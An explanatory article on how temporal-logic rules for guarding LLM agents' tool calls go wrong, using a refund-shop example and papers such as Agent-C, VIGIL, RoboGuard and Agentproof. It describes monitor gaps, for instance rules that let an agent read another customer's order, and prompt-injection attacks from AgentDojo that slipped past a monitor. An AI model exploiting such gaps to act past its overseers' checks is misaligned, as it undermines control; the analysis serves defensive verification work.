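# Specification errors in temporal-logic safety properties for AI agents

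## What does a temporal-logic safety property say about an agent?

Temporal logic is a family of notations for statements about order in time, such as that one event comes before another or that something never happens. Amir Pnueli introduced linear temporal logic (LTL) to computer science in 1977 to reason about programs, and engineers later used it to check hardware and communication protocols. In the last few years, researchers have applied it to AI agents, programs in which a large language model chooses actions and carries them out by calling tools, for instance to look up a record, send a message or pay out money.

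Order matters for such agents because a tool call that is harmless at one point in a run can breach policy at another. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a customer asks a retail agent to take back a digital camera. Policy requires the agent to confirm the customer's identity before looking up the order. An agent running under DynaGuard, a guardrail in which a second language model judges the output, looked up the order and disclosed the details without doing so. The lookup was an ordinary call that breached policy only because no identity check came before it, and a filter that examines calls one at a time cannot express that requirement.

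### Traces, propositions and operators

A temporal-logic property describes traces, each of which is the ordered record of one agent run. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) stores each step of a trace as the tool's name, its arguments, the result and the step's position in the run. Formulas combine atomic propositions, which are basic statements that are true or false at a step, for example that the agent called a search tool, or that it called the tool with a particular query.

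Take a shop's customer-service agent. Its tools are verify_identity(u), which checks who customer u is; read_order(o); refund(o), which pays back order o; store_credit(o), which gives the customer credit instead; and send_message. Three more events come from people: approve(o), when a member of staff approves a refund on order o, and open_review and close_review, which mark the beginning and end of a review of the case. One event occurs per step. The shop's policy is "no refund without approval", and an engineer who leaves the order number aside for the moment might write it as

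G(refund → O approve)

The arrow means "if … then", G means "at every step", and O means "at some point so far". The whole formula means that at every step, if a refund happens, an approval has happened by then.

It matters who can make approve true. The guard in *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) accepts a customer's confirmation only from a trusted record, so a claim of confirmation from the model or from a note planted in a tool's output doesn't count. Likewise, in the shop, a message containing the word "approved" is a send_message event and leaves approve false.

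LTL has future operators, which concern the current step and later ones, and past operators, which concern the steps up to now. The sign ¬ means "not".

| Operator | Reading at the current step | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| G p (always) | p holds now and at every later step | G ¬refund: no refund from here on |
| F p (eventually) | p holds now or at some later step | F send_message: a message goes out sooner or later |
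| X p (next) | p holds at the next step | X send_message: the next event is a message |
| p U q (until) | q holds now or later, and p holds at every step before that | ¬refund U approve: an approval comes, with no refund before it |
| p W q (weak until) | as U, except that q may never come, and p then holds throughout | ¬refund W approve: no refund before an approval, if one ever comes |
| O p (once) | p held at some step so far, the current one included | O approve: someone has approved |
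| Y p (previous) | there was a previous step, and p held there | Y approve: the last event was an approval |
| p S q (since) | q held at some step so far, and p has held at every step after it up to now | ¬close_review S open_review: a review is open |

These readings are precise enough to compute with. O p is true at step i if p is true at some step j ≤ i. p S q is true at step i if q is true at some step k ≤ i and p is true at every step j such that k < j ≤ i. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the trace's first step. *Policy Change for Treelike Monitors* (2026) uses the same definitions of "previous" and "since" and adds time limits, which would let the shop specify that an approval expires.

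The trace ⟨approve, refund⟩ satisfies the policy because the implication is true at both steps. Step 1 is not a refund, so the "if" part is false and the implication is true. Step 2 is a refund, and O approve is true there because step 1 is an approval. The trace ⟨refund, approve⟩ violates the policy at step 1, which is a refund with no approval at or before that step. The approval at step 2 doesn't change this, because O approve covers only the current and earlier steps.

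Other traces give less obvious results. The trace ⟨approve, refund, refund⟩ satisfies the formula because an approval stays on record permanently. The trace ⟨read_order, send_message⟩ also satisfies it because it contains no refund. We can't determine from the formula whether the shop meant one approval to cover two refunds.

A rule's meaning can depend on whether its terms stand for lasting states or momentary events. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) writes the ban on reading data without authentication as G(¬auth → ¬access), where auth is true for as long as the agent is authenticated. Suppose the shop's engineer copies the pattern as G(¬approve → ¬refund), but approve is true only at the step where the approval occurs. The formula then forbids every refund, because no step contains both an approval and a refund. The operator O turns a momentary event into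 a lasting fact, since O approve stays true once approve has occurred.

The same goes for what counts as a step. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) counts only the agent's own actions as steps, so X refers to the agent's next action. In the shop, people's events are steps too. The trace ⟨approve, refund, open_review, send_message⟩ therefore violates G(refund → X send_message), because open_review, a person's event, comes between the refund and the message. If only the agent's actions counted, the message would come right after the refund and the trace would satisfy the property.

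### Safety and liveness

In the technical sense, a safety property is one whose violations always show after a finite number of steps, whether or not they cause harm. Leslie Lamport's informal version is that a safety property rules out some "bad thing" and a liveness property demands some "good thing". *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made this exact. It treats a property P as a set of infinite executions, and extends an execution that stops by repeating its last state forever. P is a safety property if every execution outside P has a finite beginning that cannot be continued into an execution in P. P is a liveness property if every finite beginning can be continued into an execution in P.

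The shop's policy is a safety property by this test. Any run that breaks it contains a first refund with no approval before it, and nothing that happens afterwards can repair the run. By contrast, G(refund → F send_message), which requires that a message eventually follow each refund, is a liveness property. After ⟨approve, refund⟩ the message is still missing but may come later, and any other beginning can also be continued in a way that satisfies the rule. (This leaves open what the rule requires of a run that ends.) If the message must come within three steps of the refund, the rule becomes a safety property, because a run that goes three steps without a message can't be repaired.

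Some formulas are neither safety nor liveness properties. Alpern and Schneider give "until" as an example, and they prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. In the shop, ¬refund U approve splits into ¬refund W approve, which is equivalent to the policy formula above, and F approve, which requires an approval at some point. An engineer who writes U instead of W by mistake therefore also requires that an approval occur. Xiao and colleagues' worked example for a refund agent has this stronger form. It requires an approval, allows no refunds before it and caps the amount at $42. If it were applied to every session, a conversation in which the customer only asked about a delivery date would fail.

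Pure safety properties have the opposite weakness, because an idle agent satisfies them. In *MENTOR*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) consider a travel-booking agent with two rules: no booking before a distance check, and no flights on routes under 500 km. An agent that checks the distance and then stops obeys both. They therefore add an F formula for a successful booking and block the agent from ending the session while the booking is outstanding.

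The agent literature uses "safety property" more loosely than Alpern and Schneider do. Dantas and colleagues define a "plan safety property" as any temporal formula over an agent's actions and states, which includes liveness properties. Alpern and Schneider's narrower sense is the useful one for enforcement, because a program can stop a run at the moment of violation only if the violation happens at a specific point in the run.

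### Checking every run, or the run in progress

The policy formula corresponds to a finite automaton, a small machine with three states. It starts in "waiting". From there, an approval moves it to "approved" and a refund moves it to "violated", and it then stays in that state whatever happens next. Any other event leaves it in "waiting". Engineers can use such an automaton in two ways.

Model checking decides whether every run of a model satisfies the property. The model might be a workflow graph whose arrows show which event can follow which. The checker pairs points in the graph with states of the automaton and explores every pair reachable from the initial one. If a reachable pair contains the state "violated", the path to it is a counterexample, such as verify_identity, read_order, refund. In *Agentproof* (2026), Melwin Xavier and colleagues do this for agent workflow graphs. They also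 run the same compiled rules as monitors, which takes one table lookup per event.

A runtime monitor reads only the run in progress. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) argues that it needs three verdicts: false if no continuation can satisfy the property, true if every continuation will, and inconclusive otherwise. For the shop's policy, these match "violated", "approved" and "waiting". After a single approval the verdict is permanently true, so the policy as written places no further limit on the run, however many refunds follow. In an agent system, the monitor usually sits between the model and the tools, so it can check a proposed refund and block it before any money moves if it would violate the policy.

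Model checking can miss behavior that the model leaves out. Leucker and Schallhart point out that an implementation may behave slightly differently from its model, and that the number of states to explore is often huge. Many agents also have no fixed workflow, and the language model may call any tool at any step. An accurate model of such an agent includes the run ⟨refund⟩, so the check fails and the engineer learns only that a guard is necessary.

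Monitoring needs no model, but it gives no information about runs that have not happened, and it cannot refute an unbounded "eventually" while the run continues. It also misses anything that isn't recorded. Xiao and colleagues replayed runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides an attacker's instructions in tool outputs. In 82% of the attacks their monitor let through, the agent made no malicious tool call; some of these attacks worked through the agent's written reply. In the other 18%, the agent made a harmful call whose arguments were all legitimate values.

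### Specification errors

Model checkers and monitors check an agent's behavior against the formula. Sankar and colleagues went further than most by proving in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, that their guard's decision agrees with the temporal logic on every possible history. On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, unguarded agents executed at least 33 calls that the formal policy forbids, and guarded agents executed none. However, when a language model judged the runs against the original English policy, it still flagged 5.6% of the guarded runs, compared with 9.7% of the unguarded ones. The judge makes mistakes, so the 5.6% is a rough figure. The formal policy covers only the part of the English policy that can be enforced through tool calls. The proof doesn't cover the rest, or show that the engineers formalized their part correctly.

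*Policy Change for Treelike Monitors* defines a policy as a set of traces, much as Alpern and Schneider define a property as a set of executions. A specification error is then any difference between A, the set of traces a formula accepts, and M, the set its author meant it to accept. The formula may accept bad runs (in A but not M), reject good runs (in M but not A), or both. For example, G(refund → Y approve) requires an approval in the step immediately before every refund. It rejects ⟨approve, read_order, refund⟩, where the agent only reread the order before issuing the refund, and it accepts a trace where an approval for one order is immediately followed by a refund on another.

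Two rules that Kamath and colleagues print for their retail agent each seem to contain a fault. The policy lets customers identify themselves by email or by name and zip code, but the rule on order lookups names only the email tool, so it would block the lookup for a customer who gave a name and zip code. The policy also allows a refund to the original payment method or to a gift card already in the customer's account. The refund rule tests whether the payment identifier contains the text "gift_card", so a stranger's gift card would pass. Kamath and colleagues call this second rule a faithful translation. Other rules in their full set, or the refund tool itself, may well close both gaps, but a checker that has only the formula cannot detect either one.

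Some mismatches are deliberate. Sankar and colleagues state openly that two of their rules are stricter than the benchmark's policy, and those two account for 164 of the 1,702 calls that their guard stopped on τ²-bench. The rules can refuse runs that are good under the benchmark's policy, but they may still be correct relative to what Sankar and colleagues intended. The set M therefore depends on whose intentions define it, and usually nobody has written it down. Anand and colleagues approximate it by having one language model label sample traces as compliant or not, and revising the formulas until they agree with the labels. They note that agreement is evidence of a match but does not prove that the formulas capture every requirement.

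Specification errors in agent rules take several recurring forms. A property passes vacuously when it holds but part of it has no effect on the result. For example, if the log records the refund tool as issue_refund, the proposition refund may never be true. A set of properties is incomplete when it doesn't constrain some behaviour its author cared about, such as an agent compensating customers through store_credit without asking anyone. A property is mis-scoped when it applies to the wrong stretch of a run or to the wrong object or person. In Anand and colleagues' travel example, if the property left out the route, one short distance would be enough to ban flights everywhere.

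## How does a written policy become a property that a tool can check?

Suppose the shop's written policy has three sentences: identify the customer before opening an order, pay no refund without staff approval, and refund an order at most once. An engineer who wants a program to enforce this policy must decide which events to record, define propositions over those events, pick a pattern for each sentence, write the formulas, and choose when the program checks them. Any of these decisions can change which traces the finished rule accepts.

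### Events and propositions

A formula can refer only to what the trace contains. Written policies often depend on something that isn't a tool call, such as a customer's consent, so the engineer has to create an event for it. For example, Kamath and colleagues tested their system, Agent-C, on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, whose retail policy requires an explicit "yes" from the customer before the agent changes the database. They added a tool named action_confirmed, which only records the consent in the trace. Because the agent itself calls this tool, a rule that requires the call establishes only that the agent reported a confirmation, and the customer may not have given one.

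The engineer then maps recorded events to propositions, and the tool's name is rarely enough. In the shop, a call to verify_identity(u) can fail, so the proposition "u is identified" has to depend on the call's result. Agent-C's rules require the output of an identification call to differ from the text "Error: user not found". Because the comparison is literal, a failed lookup would count as an identification if a later version of the tool worded its error differently.

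Some facts appear in neither a tool call's arguments nor its output. For example, the owner of order 5 may appear only in the database. For each event, Agent-C therefore stores the tool's name, arguments and output, along with values that it reads from the tools' data just before the call. The tools' developers supply the functions that read these values, so a bug in one of these functions affects every rule that uses it.

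### Patterns

Most temporal rules follow one of a few patterns. In *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett (1999) collected 555 specifications written for model checkers and similar tools, and matched 511 (92%) to a pattern in their catalogue. The catalogue pairs each pattern with a scope, the stretch of the run over which it applies. The survey predates language-model agents by two decades, so the 92% isn't an estimate for agent policies, but the same patterns recur there. For example, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, describe an agent monitor whose rules include absence, precedence and response.

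| Pattern | Rule for the shop | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Absence | The agent never gives store credit | G ¬store_credit |
| Precedence | No refund without an earlier approval | G(refund → O approve) |
| Response | A message follows every refund | G(refund → F send_message) |
| Bounded count | At most one refund | G(refund → ¬Y O refund) |

In the last row, Y O refund is true if a refund happened before the current step, so the formula allows only the first refund in a run. A customer who returns two orders in that run would be refunded for only one. The policy is "refund an order at most once", so the formula needs the order number: G(refund(o) → ¬Y O refund(o)) for every order o.

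A policy written in English often fits more than one pattern. "Refunds follow approval" could mean that each refund needs an earlier approval, which is a precedence property, or that each approval must lead to a refund, which is the response property G(approve → F refund). The trace ⟨approve, send_message⟩ complies with the precedence property, but the response property still requires a refund.

Combining patterns can also add requirements by accident. Suppose the shop wants a review, then an approval, before any refund. An engineer might join two precedence rules, G(refund → O approve) and G(approve → O open_review). The second formula restricts every approval, so the trace ⟨approve, send_message⟩ violates the pair even though it contains no refund. The formula G(refund → O(approve ∧ O open_review)), where ∧ means "and", restricts only refunds. Kamath and colleagues warn of the same effect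 when developers chain Agent-C's precedence rules.

### Where the check takes place

An engineer can check a rule against a workflow graph before deployment, as *Agentproof* does, or against a complete plan before the agent starts executing it. Both checks happen early enough to prevent a bad run from starting. However, neither check can use the results of tool calls, so a plan to verify the customer and then read the order passes even if the verification will fail.

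A program that checks each proposed call can use all the earlier results and can still stop the call, but it can't detect that the agent is heading for a dead end. The program can also run this check while the language model is generating text, discard a bad call, and have the model write another before anything leaves the model. Agent-C does this when it has access to the model's internals.

### Agent-C's authentication rule

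The basic rule in Agent-C has the form before(A, condition 1, B, condition 2). It means that whenever the agent calls tool A and condition 1 is true, the agent must already have called tool B in a way that makes condition 2 true. In shortened notation, the rule that Kamath and colleagues print for identifying the customer before an order lookup is

before(get_order_details(o), true, f: find_user_id_by_email, output(f) ≠ error ∧ owner(o) = output(f) ∧ exists(o))

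Here f labels the earlier identification call, and "true" makes the rule cover every order lookup. The final condition requires that the identification succeeded, that the identified customer owns the order, and that the order exists.

Agent-C translates the rule into first-order logic, in which ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is":

∀t [tool(t) = get_order_details → ∃t′ < t (tool(t′) = find_user_id_by_email ∧ output(t′) ≠ error ∧ owner(order(t)) = output(t′) ∧ exists(order(t)))]

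The variables t and t′ are positions in the trace. This is a precedence property in which "there is an earlier position t′" replaces the operator O. Because the positions are named, the property can compare values from two steps, here the owner of the order at step t and the customer identified at step t′.

When the model proposes a call, Agent-C appends it to the trace and passes the trace and the rules to Z3, an SMT solver, which determines whether a set of logical constraints over numbers, text and other data has a solution. Here, a solution is a continuation of the trace that satisfies all the rules. Suppose an earlier identification returned customer 17 and the model now wants to look up order 5. If customer 17 owns the order, a solution exists and the call goes ahead. If customer 23 owns it, no later event can supply the missing identification, so no solution exists and Agent-C refuses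 the call. A refusal corresponds to the verdict "false" in Leucker and Schallhart's scheme. Kamath and colleagues chose not to require every continuation to satisfy the rules, because an agent that has behaved well so far could always misbehave later.

After a refusal, Agent-C has the model try again. With open-weight models, the model generates the tool's name and then the arguments one by one, and Agent-C checks each argument's type. Once the call is complete, Agent-C queries the solver. If the solver finds no solution, Agent-C deletes the text back to the tool's name and the model generates a different call. Providers of closed models don't expose the token probabilities this requires, so with those models Agent-C prompts again from the start. If it runs out of attempts, it adds an error message to the model's context, and the agent can then change course or pass the customer to a human.

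Fine-grained regeneration mostly reduces the amount of text discarded. With Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on retail tasks, Agent-C discarded about 18 tokens per invocation when it could backtrack and about 257 when it had to reprompt. The agent also completed more tasks, 42.1% with backtracking compared with 36.5% with reprompting.

The printed rule leaves out the policy's other route, identification by name and zip code. Two other rules in the same paper, for reading a customer's profile and for cancelling an order, accept either route. The paper prints only this version of the lookup rule, and the full rule set is in the project's code repository. The email-only version is probably a simplification for the reader, because several simulated customers in the printed tasks give a name and zip code but no email, and a rule that blocked order lookups for them would have made the agent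 fail many retail tasks. Instead, the share of retail tasks completed in line with policy rose under Agent-C for all five models tested, including from 11.3% to 42.1% with Qwen3-8B and from 76.5% to 80.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### What the conformance score measures

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 165 ordinary τ-bench tasks and on 34 adversarial tasks of their own, in which the simulated customer wants something that the policy forbids, such as changing someone else's order. In the conference abstract, Kamath and colleagues report that conformance to policy rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Utility, the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed while also conforming, rose from 66.1% to 69.3% and from 61.0% to 64.3%. (The preprint's abstract gives higher utility figures, 71.8% to 75.2% and 66.1% to 70.6%, but the preprint's own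 tables work out to the conference figures.)

The two starting figures for conformance are averages over all 199 tasks, and they hide large differences:

| Tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5, unguarded | GPT-5, unguarded |
|---|---|---|
| Retail, ordinary (115) | 93.0% | 91.9% |
| Airline, ordinary (50) | 70.0% | 71.3% |
| Retail, adversarial (17) | 23.5% | 70.6% |
| Airline, adversarial (17) | 47.1% | 78.4% |
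| All (199) | 77.4% | 83.7% |

With Agent-C, every one of these figures is 100%.

The gain in utility does not necessarily mean that the agent finishes more tasks. An unguarded agent that finishes a task but skips a required confirmation scores zero. If a guard makes the same agent ask first, it scores one. The airline figures also have a low ceiling. Utility there was about 43% for both models under Agent-C, and Princeton's *Benchmark* page leaves out some of the 50 airline tasks because of faults such as references to past dates, which make the requested actions impossible.

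Kamath and colleagues write that they analyzed each trace after the run had ended, and they define conformance as obeying "the policies specified", which could mean the English policy or the formal rules. The difference matters because they also prove that every run that Agent-C lets end normally satisfies the formal rules. If they scored conformance against those rules, the 100% result follows from the proof, and the experiment confirms only that the program works as designed.

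The results suggest that the runs were graded against the formal rules. The English policy includes clauses that no rule over tool calls can enforce. For example, the agent may not give subjective recommendations, and it may transfer a customer to a human only if it can't handle the request itself. A grader using the whole policy would have had to find no violation of these clauses in any run by five models, the smallest of which has 8 billion parameters. That seems unlikely, since a language model that Sankar and colleagues used to judge guarded runs against an English policy flagged 5.6% of them. Kamath and colleagues also tested AgentSpec, another guardrail, after writing the same policies in its own rule language. Its runs scored only 84.1% on ordinary retail tasks with Qwen3-32B, so Kamath and colleagues can't have graded each guardrail by its own rules. They may have graded every system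 by Agent-C's rules.

When the same rules both constrain an agent and score its runs, the score cannot reveal an error in the rules. Suppose the lookup rule lacked the condition owner(o) = output(f). The agent could then identify one customer and read another's order, the guard would allow it, and the scorer would count the run as conforming. The score would be 100% whether the rule was faulty or correct. AgentLTL, by Elkoussy and Perez, has the same problem because it uses one specification both to score finished traces and to control tool calls. Its score is informative about an agent that runs without the guard, but it still measures only agreement with the formulas.

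Utility is a partial external check on the rules, because τ-bench's own tester determines whether the agent completed the task. Utility would fall if a rule wrongly blocked necessary calls, but it may not change if a rule is too permissive, since most ordinary customers don't ask for anything improper.

The adversarial tasks could have caught overly permissive rules, because Kamath and colleagues listed by hand the calls that would count as malicious in each task. They report 0% harm for Agent-C. But their table of metrics counts a run as harmful only if it also failed to conform, so a malicious call that the rules permit isn't counted as harm, and 100% conformance guarantees 0% harm. Elsewhere they describe harm as simply making the listed calls, which would be an independent test of the rules. The reported numbers fit both definitions, so they don't show which one was used.

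### Rules written by a language model

Writing such rules takes training, so Kamath and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write them. They gave it the tools, the English policy, the available database functions and one complete handwritten rule as an example. With Claude's rules, Qwen3-8B scored 100% conformance and 42.11% utility on the ordinary retail tasks, the same as with the handwritten rules. Kamath and colleagues conclude that language models can translate written policies into rules.

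The only pair of rules printed side by side casts some doubt on this. Both concern get_user_details, the tool that reads a customer's profile. The handwritten rule requires that an earlier identification returned the customer whose profile the agent is about to read. Claude's rule requires an earlier successful identification but doesn't check that it returned the same customer. If the agent identifies customer 17 and then reads the profile of customer 23, it violates the handwritten rule but satisfies Claude's, though another rule in Claude's set may forbid it.

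Claude's rule also has a part meant to ensure that the agent reads the profile before it cancels, modifies, returns or exchanges anything. This part consists of six "before" rules joined by "or". A "before" rule is true if the agent never calls the rule's first tool, so a run that leaves even one of the six tools unused satisfies the whole part, which will therefore almost never block a call.

Kamath and colleagues describe both rules as correct and the additional checks as redundant. The identical scores are not enough to confirm this, because ordinary customers have little reason to ask for a stranger's profile, and the paper reports no adversarial test of Claude's rules.

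### Rules from documents and from surroundings

Agent-C's developers write rules for a fixed set of tools. VIGIL instead handles agents that use skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools from outside vendors. Each skill's documentation states in plain English what the agent may do with it. VIGIL first turns the raw record of a run into typed events and collects the actions, argument names and values that occur in it. It then compiles the documentation into rules that use this vocabulary, which guards against rules that refer to a tool by a name that never appears in the record. An SMT solver checks each pending call against these rules.

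Li and colleagues illustrate this with a recorded run in which an agent processed dashcam video. One skill estimated the camera's own motion, another used the estimate to mark moving objects, and a third checked the format of the final output. One of the rules requires validation of certain intermediate results before another skill uses them. In the notation used here, it is

G(needs_validation(x) ∧ consume(x) → O valid(x))

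The agent had validated the final output but not the motion estimate, so the run broke the rule. The variable x is essential because if the engineer had mapped every run of the format checker to a plain proposition "valid", validating any one file would have permitted the use of every later file.

Li and colleagues tested VIGIL against 152 labeled runs, which can expose a faulty rule. VIGIL caught 95.8% of the violations, and 89.6% of the runs it flagged were real violations. The other flagged runs could come from a bad translation, a misread event or a wrong label, and these figures alone don't show which. On a further 216 runs of skills from vendors including NVIDIA and Databricks, they confirmed 34 violations. They traced one to a defect in NVIDIA's own specifications, so even a perfect translation would have produced a faulty rule. The maintainer acknowledged the defect.

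*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey et al., 2025) presents RoboGuard, which adapts general safety rules to the place where a robot is working. A language model that has no access to the user's prompts receives the rules and a description of the surroundings, and writes temporal-logic constraints about specific objects and areas. A general rule against blocking exits might become G ¬park(door_2) in one building and a different formula in another. RoboGuard then checks the robot's proposed plan against the constraints. If they conflict, it synthesizes a plan that satisfies the constraints and departs as little as possible from what the user wanted.

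In VIGIL the wording of a rule depends on the run, and in RoboGuard it depends on the robot's map. Engineers therefore don't have to write a new rule for every file or door, but reviewing the general rule once isn't enough. If the map omits an exit, RoboGuard has no constraint for it, and the robot can park there without violating any formula.

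## How often do people and language models write the wrong formula?

People who have studied temporal logic often write a formula that doesn't mean the same thing as the sentence they were asked to translate. The most detailed evidence comes from *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022), a study of how users misunderstand LTL. The study began after two of the researchers attended a robot planning talk in which the speaker's introduction to LTL contained a mistake. Neither the speaker nor the audience, which knew some LTL, noticed it.

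### What the study asked

Greenman and colleagues collected answers in four rounds over two years.

| Round | Participants | Format |
|---|---|---|
| 1, spring 2020 | 90 students in a university logic course | Students wrote translation questions for one another and answered them |
| 2, spring 2021 | 57 students in the next year's course | 19 questions about a panel of red, green and blue lights |
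| 3, summer 2021 | 29 researchers with some experience of LTL | 9 questions each, drawn at random from round 2 |
| 4, spring 2022 | 11 students from a later year of the course | 19 questions about a locomotive, answered while thinking aloud |

The first round produced a list of suspected misconceptions, and the other three rounds tested that list with three types of question. Participants translated formulas into English, translated English into formulas, and judged whether a given trace satisfied a given formula. A formula counted as correct if it was logically equivalent to the expected one, even if it was written differently.

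| Wrong answers | Students, round 2 | Researchers, round 3 | Students, round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula to English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| English to formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |
| Judging a trace | 12% | 3% | 14% |

The figures for traces are the share of answers in which Greenman and colleagues found evidence of a misconception.

These error rates don't represent everyday rules. After round 1, Greenman and colleagues kept the questions that had revealed the most misconceptions, which pushes the rates up. Participants also had no tool to test their formulas and no real system to refer to. On the other hand, the sentences were short, and most of the researchers who took part worked in formal methods. The researchers' 28% is a rough figure because they wrote only 58 formulas in total.

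### The misconceptions

Greenman and colleagues sorted the wrong answers using eleven labels, eight of which describe a specific error in the logic. The table gives an example of each of these errors, and the last column shows how often it occurred among the 398 formulas that participants wrote in rounds 2 to 4. One answer can contain several errors.

| Label | Meant | Written | Effect of the difference | Count |
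|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImplicitG | G(x → G y) | G(x → y) | y must hold only when x does, and may stop afterwards | 64 |
| OtherImplicit | F x ∧ G(x → X G ¬x) | F(x ∧ X G ¬x) | x may happen several times instead of once | 42 |
| BadStateQuantification | x U y | (G x) U y | unless y holds at once, x must hold forever | 25 |
| BadStateIndex | x U (y ∧ F z) | (x U y) ∧ F z | z may come before y | 17 |
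| BadProp | G x | G y | the formula constrains the wrong fact | 17 |
| ImplicitF | F x | x | x must hold at the first step | 13 |
| WeakU | x U y | F y ∧ (x U y) | none, but the writer thinks U lets y never come | 2 |
| ExclusiveU | x U (¬x ∧ y) | x U y | x may still hold when y arrives | 0 |

The other three labels cover missing parentheses, answers too convoluted to classify, and formulas that fit a defensible reading of the English. In the last group, some participants took "Blue will turn on" to mean that the light starts off, while the question's author meant only that it would be on now or later.

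The most common error was a missing G. Suppose a rule forbids store credit for the rest of a run once a review has opened. The correct formula is G(open_review → G ¬store_credit). Without the inner G, the formula restricts only the step at which the review opens. Only one event occurs per step in the shop, so that step can't contain store credit anyway, and no run can violate this formula.

Another error came up when participants had to write that a light is on in exactly one state. Twelve students in round 2, three in round 4 and two formal-methods researchers treated F as if it referred to the first time something happens. In the shop, the same mistake turns "exactly one refund" into F(refund ∧ X G ¬refund). The trace ⟨refund, refund, send_message⟩ satisfies this formula because no refund follows the second one, even though the customer is refunded twice.

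Participants were confused about U mostly when reading formulas. Half of the students in round 2 and 9 of the 11 in round 4 read U as if it meant W, which allows the second event never to happen. A reviewer who made this mistake would accept `¬refund U approve` for the shop without noticing that it requires an approval in every session.

Notation caused some errors too. In round 2, the students used Electrum, a language in which X is written as "after". Some wrote "Red after (not Red)", as one would in English, but Electrum's "after" takes only one argument. Electrum silently inserted an "and" between the two terms and accepted the result, a valid formula with a different meaning. Greenman and colleagues reported this to the board that maintains Alloy, the modeling tool Electrum builds on, and the board agreed to restrict the automatic "and" to line breaks.

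### Why writing formulas went worst

Greenman and colleagues didn't test why participants did so much worse at writing formulas than at reading them, but the answers suggest some reasons. English often leaves "always" unsaid, so someone writing a formula has to realize that it needs a G, which someone reading the formula can see. In every round, at least one answer to each writing question was missing a G. English is also ambiguous, and 18 answers in round 2 fitted a reasonable but unintended reading of the question. After Greenman and colleagues reworded some questions, there was only one such answer in round 3 and none in round 4.

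Part of the gap may come from the grading. A participant can translate Red U Green as "Red is on until Green is on" without knowing whether Green must ever come on, and the answer looks correct. A written formula commits the participant to one meaning. Greenman and colleagues added the trace questions partly because such word-for-word translations reveal so little. The gap in understanding could therefore be smaller than the one between 23% and 47%, but 47% is the relevant figure for an engineer who has to write an agent's rules.

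### Response in place of precedence

Writing a response property in place of a precedence property is especially dangerous for rules about permission. The shop's policy is the precedence property G(refund → O approve). An engineer might instead write the response property G(refund → F approve), since both can seem to mean "every refund has an approval".

The finished run ⟨approve, refund⟩ is what the shop wants, but it violates the engineer's formula. Step 2 is a refund, so F approve must be true there, which requires an approval at step 2 or later, and none comes. The run ⟨refund, approve⟩ satisfies the formula because the approval at step 2 follows the refund at step 1, even though the refund was issued before anyone approved it.

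| Finished run | G(refund → O approve) | G(refund → F approve) |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨refund⟩ | rejects | rejects |
| ⟨refund, approve⟩ | rejects | accepts |
| ⟨approve, refund⟩ | accepts | rejects |
| ⟨approve, refund, approve⟩ | accepts | accepts |

The first row shows how the mistake could survive testing. The obvious test for "no refund without approval" is a run with a refund and no approval, and both formulas reject it. To tell them apart, the engineer needs a run that contains both events in a known order.

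The faulty formula also can't stop a refund at runtime. An approval could always arrive later, so the monitor never returns "false" after a refund. The guard built by Anand and colleagues enforces outstanding obligations by blocking the agent from ending a session while one is open. With this formula, such a guard would let the agent issue the refund, then block the agent from ending the session until someone approved. If staff had approved the refund beforehand, the guard would require a second approval.

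It isn't known how common this mistake is. The five writing questions that Greenman and colleagues print include a response property (whenever Red is on, Blue is on then or later) but no precedence property. Their participants also had only future operators, so they couldn't have used the past operator O.

### The approval rule in Agentproof

*Agentproof* offers a published example that comes close to this mistake. Its rule language has seven forms:

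| Form | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G !a | a never occurs |
| a -> F b | after a, b must occur before a occurs again |
| a U b | a holds at every step until b occurs |
| a -> F[<=k] b | after a, b must occur within k steps |
| a -> F b -> F c | after a, b and then c must occur before a occurs again |
| (A) AND (B) | both rules hold |
| (A) OR (B) | at least one rule holds |

The tool extracts a workflow graph from code written for one of four agent frameworks, including LangGraph and CrewAI, and model-checks the graph against each rule's automaton. Because the search treats every branch as possible, it may flag a path the agent would never take, but it won't miss a violating path in the graph.

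Xavier and colleagues tested the tool on 18 workflows of their own, each with 5 to 12 nodes, and wrote 15 policies for them. Five of the policies have the form a -> F b, including "tool:deploy -> F tool:approve", for software deployments, and "tool:draft_email -> F tool:human_review".

The paper spells out the automaton for this form. It starts in an idle state. A deployment moves it to "waiting", and an approval moves it back to idle. It enters "violated" only if a second deployment occurs while it is waiting. Compare this with a rule that every deployment needs an earlier approval:

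| Trace | Agentproof's automaton | Approval required first |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨deploy⟩ | accepts | rejects |
| ⟨deploy, approve⟩ | accepts | rejects |
| ⟨approve, deploy⟩ | accepts | accepts |
| ⟨deploy, deploy⟩ | rejects | rejects |
| ⟨approve, deploy, deploy⟩ | rejects | accepts |

Agentproof's form also differs from the ordinary response property G(deploy → F approve). It is stricter about repeated deployments, since it rejects ⟨deploy, deploy, approve⟩, which the response property accepts. But it doesn't require approval after the last deployment in a run, so it accepts two runs that the response property rejects: ⟨approve, deploy⟩, where the agent gets approval first, and ⟨deploy⟩, where nobody approves the deployment at all.

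The paper calls this policy "deploy_requires_approval" and bases it on the change-management controls in SOC 2, a set of auditing criteria. The name suggests that approval should come before deployment. Even if a company wanted sign-off afterward, the rule would be too weak, because it accepts ⟨deploy⟩, which contains no approval at all.

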